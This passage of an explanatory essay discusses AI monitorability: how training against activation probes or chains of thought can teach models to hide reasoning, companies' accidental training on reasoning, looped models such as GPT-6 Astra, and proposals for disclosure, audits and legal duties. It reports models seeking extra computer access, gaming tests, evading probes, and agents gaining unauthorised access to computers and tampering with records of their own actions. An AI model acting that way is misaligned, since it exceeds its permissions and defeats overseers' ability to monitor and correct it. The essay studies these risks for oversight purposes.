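The same problem arises when developers penalise something they have read from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, explains it with an invented network whose internal state is three numbers. Researchers find that thoughts about cats point in the direction w = (0.8, 0, 0.35). Their probe scores an activation h by

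score = w · h

and training lowers the reward whenever the score is high. If thinking about cats helps the network with its task, the network does best by continuing to do so in some direction the probe doesn't measure. Moving the concept to (0, 1, 0), for example, brings the score to zero. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so it has far more places to put a concept.

Suppressing a concept after training is a little different, because the network can no longer freely move the concept elsewhere. But the network may still reach the same conclusion through related concepts. If the concept of cats is suppressed, for example, it may use the concept of cats as a figure of speech. Astral Codex Ten argues that blocking the related concepts as well would damage so much else that the model might become useless.

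Suppressing the internal signs of bad behaviour in a model can also remove a restraint on that behaviour. Anthropic found patterns in Claude Mythos Preview that represented security risks and unsafe code, and that were active when the model tried to give itself more access to a computer. Suppressing these patterns made the model more aggressive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had been using them to recognise risky actions and hold back. This test was on a finished model, so it doesn't show whether training would teach a model to evade a read-out, but it does suggest that a developer who trains against a worrying read-out may not know what role the underlying patterns play.

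A translator that turns activations into sentences would be no safer as a training target. Penalising a model whenever the translation sounded alarming could favour activations that the translator turns into harmless-sounding sentences.

### Keeping the representation out of the reward

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz draws from these findings the general rule that developers should train on a model's output but never on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour. A developer who breaks this rule gains some good behaviour but risks losing the ability to check whether the model is misbehaving.

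This goes against an older view that supervising a system's reasoning is safer than judging only its results. The research organisation Ought called such supervision "safety by construction", and the last stage of Lanham's 2022 agenda allowed for training models to reason acceptably. The view made sense because a system rewarded only for results may reach them by means nobody would approve of, as OpenAI's model did with its tests. Baker and colleagues don't dismiss it, and suggest developers might supervise part of the reasoning and leave the rest unsupervised, or reward reasoning for being easy to follow.

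Rewarding plain language seems less dangerous than penalising admissions of guilt, because a plainly worded admission would score well. It would also counter the drift towards private language that training on results alone allows. But the scorer can judge only whether the text looks clear, so a false account could score higher than a true one by looking clearer.

### Whether developers have kept to the rule

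The leading companies say they try to keep reasoning out of the reward, but in 2026 it emerged that two of them had failed to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, worried mainly about what this implied for more powerful systems, when a few people may be overseeing a lot of unreliable AI labour.

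OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer found this fairly persuasive and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have caused.

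*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* suggests that Anthropic's accidents may explain why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did. This is a guess, and OpenAI's newer models have since caught up. But the accidents show that a company can break the rule unintentionally and find out only later, so a stated policy is weak evidence that any particular model's reasoning was not subject to the pressure.

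Pachocki thinks the rule is becoming harder to apply. It was simple when a model reasoned in private and then gave an answer. A current agent writes to people, uses tools and works with other AI systems while it is still reasoning. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, and they are no longer clearly separate from the reasoning around them. The household robot's makers would have the same difficulty if its drawings also served as messages to the owner. They would want to train it to draw pictures that people like, but the controller follows those same pictures.

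Even if developers never supervised a model's reasoning, only part of what the model does would stay readable. Pachocki notes that leaving reasoning unsupervised removes a direct incentive to hide misaligned aims there, but doesn't make a model write down tendencies it can act on without writing. He describes OpenAI's ability to rely on the method as "progressively diminishing" and is looking for ways to combine it with monitors that read activations.

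### The pressure to drop the written step

Reasoning in written tokens is inefficient because each token requires another pass through the network, yet carries very little information back to the lowest layer. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, avoid some of this inefficiency by reusing their layers before they write. Their supporters expect them to need fewer written tokens and to handle kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Fortune (2026) notes that the savings matter at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models.

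Under this kind of pressure, *mimic-video* already passes activations to the robot's controller instead of finished pictures. For language models, the issue became public on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique (recurrent depth) had improved GPT-6 Astra's performance while causing it to reveal less of its thinking.

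Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with Roger on hidden reasoning, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He acknowledged that the amount of looping in Astra seemed limited. He mainly feared that a company that found the technique profitable would then extend it until the model did nearly all its reasoning in activations. Others added that rivals would probably copy the technique, and that developers would find it very hard to go back once teams of agents had begun to communicate without words.

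Pachocki replied within about four hours. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This reassured some critics. One who had described the news as very bad said the clarification was "great news", but asked companies to go no further.

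The reply deals well with the worst fear, that the model could loop indefinitely. Such a model would have many times GPT-4's depth, and a factor of two rules that out. It also rules out a hundred passes' worth of computation before each token, which one sceptic of the alarm had said would change his mind. Sheffield and colleagues' estimate implies about the same growth in depth for ordinary transformers, without looping, over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

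However, OpenAI attributes most of the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater capability. If that is right, the reply removes the concern about depth but leaves a harder one, because a company that is willing not to loop its models' layers is still unlikely to stop making them more capable.

Outsiders also cannot check the figure. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a small amount of recurrent depth. A week after the release, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still described the architecture as rumour and questioned whether looping was related to hidden reasoning at all. All of this concerns the September model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and neither the reporting nor Pachocki's statement shows how much looping it uses.

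### Whether competition would stop at a little looping

If looping twice helps, looping four times may help more, so two is not a natural place to stop. The first company to add loops gets the whole commercial benefit, while the loss of oversight affects everyone. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* concludes that companies will by default give up too much oversight.

A company has selfish reasons to keep its model readable, though, because it will struggle to use the model for important work if it can't tell what the model is doing. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring. These reasons should restrain a careful company, but they are less likely to restrain one that learns of the problem only after an accident, or that believes a competitor has already abandoned readable reasoning. Pachocki's haste to correct the reporting therefore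 makes sense, since a false rumour about OpenAI could have started the race by itself.

In its system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't state the limit. Several researchers, including some then at OpenAI, called for the leading companies to adopt a shared standard that would rule out models that reason mainly in activations.

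### Disclosure and audits

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has AI developers file these results with the AI Office.

A filing about test results might not reveal a change of architecture. Developers could disclose such a change separately without giving away their designs. Sheffield and colleagues suggest publishing a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, which requires only one number. Pachocki's statement makes a similar comparison with GPT-4, but GPT-4's depth is secret, so outsiders can't derive an absolute figure from it.

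Someone would have to verify the number. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the argument over Astra to investors trying to work out a company's finances by shouting on social media, when they need audited accounts. Ball wants the law to require independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Pachocki also favours mandatory safety standards as a condition of further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Critics of waiting for legislation reply that governments don't yet have agencies that can do this work, and that voluntary agreements will have to come first.

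### The legal case for readable systems

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) call for more than disclosure. They argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not make systems harder to scrutinise. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, above all the one in which OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access over several days to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

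Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation of that incident, said that it had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and that following so many agents was difficult even with them. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. If they had been able to reason at length in their activations, investigators would have had little evidence to check those records against.

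Legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended or could have foreseen. If the household robot's owner misses a flight and sues the manufacturer, a court may want to know whether the robot mislaid the keys or hid them, and whether the manufacturer had any warning. A year of readable drawings could help answer both questions. If the manufacturer had chosen a design that keeps no such record, the owner might be unable to prove either point, and the manufacturer would benefit from its own choice. A duty to keep systems readable would remove that advantage.

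The first objection is that every developer would have to bear the monitorability tax. A law would at least spread that burden across competitors, but only those it covers. The benefit also varies. A proof that a computer can check is equally sound however the system found it, so a general requirement would impose the tax in some cases where the benefit is very small.

Enforcement is the harder problem. A rule against deep or looped architectures would be fairly easy to state, but Astra might well have complied with it and still become harder to monitor. A rule requiring a model's reasoning to be understandable would come closer to the purpose, but a regulator would need a way to test compliance. If the test were whether the written reasoning looks clear and contains nothing alarming, companies would have a legal reason to train for that appearance, as OpenAI's penalty did in 2025. A safer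 rule would require developers to keep the reasoning and let auditors measure how much misbehaviour it reveals, with no penalty for the content of any one chain of thought.
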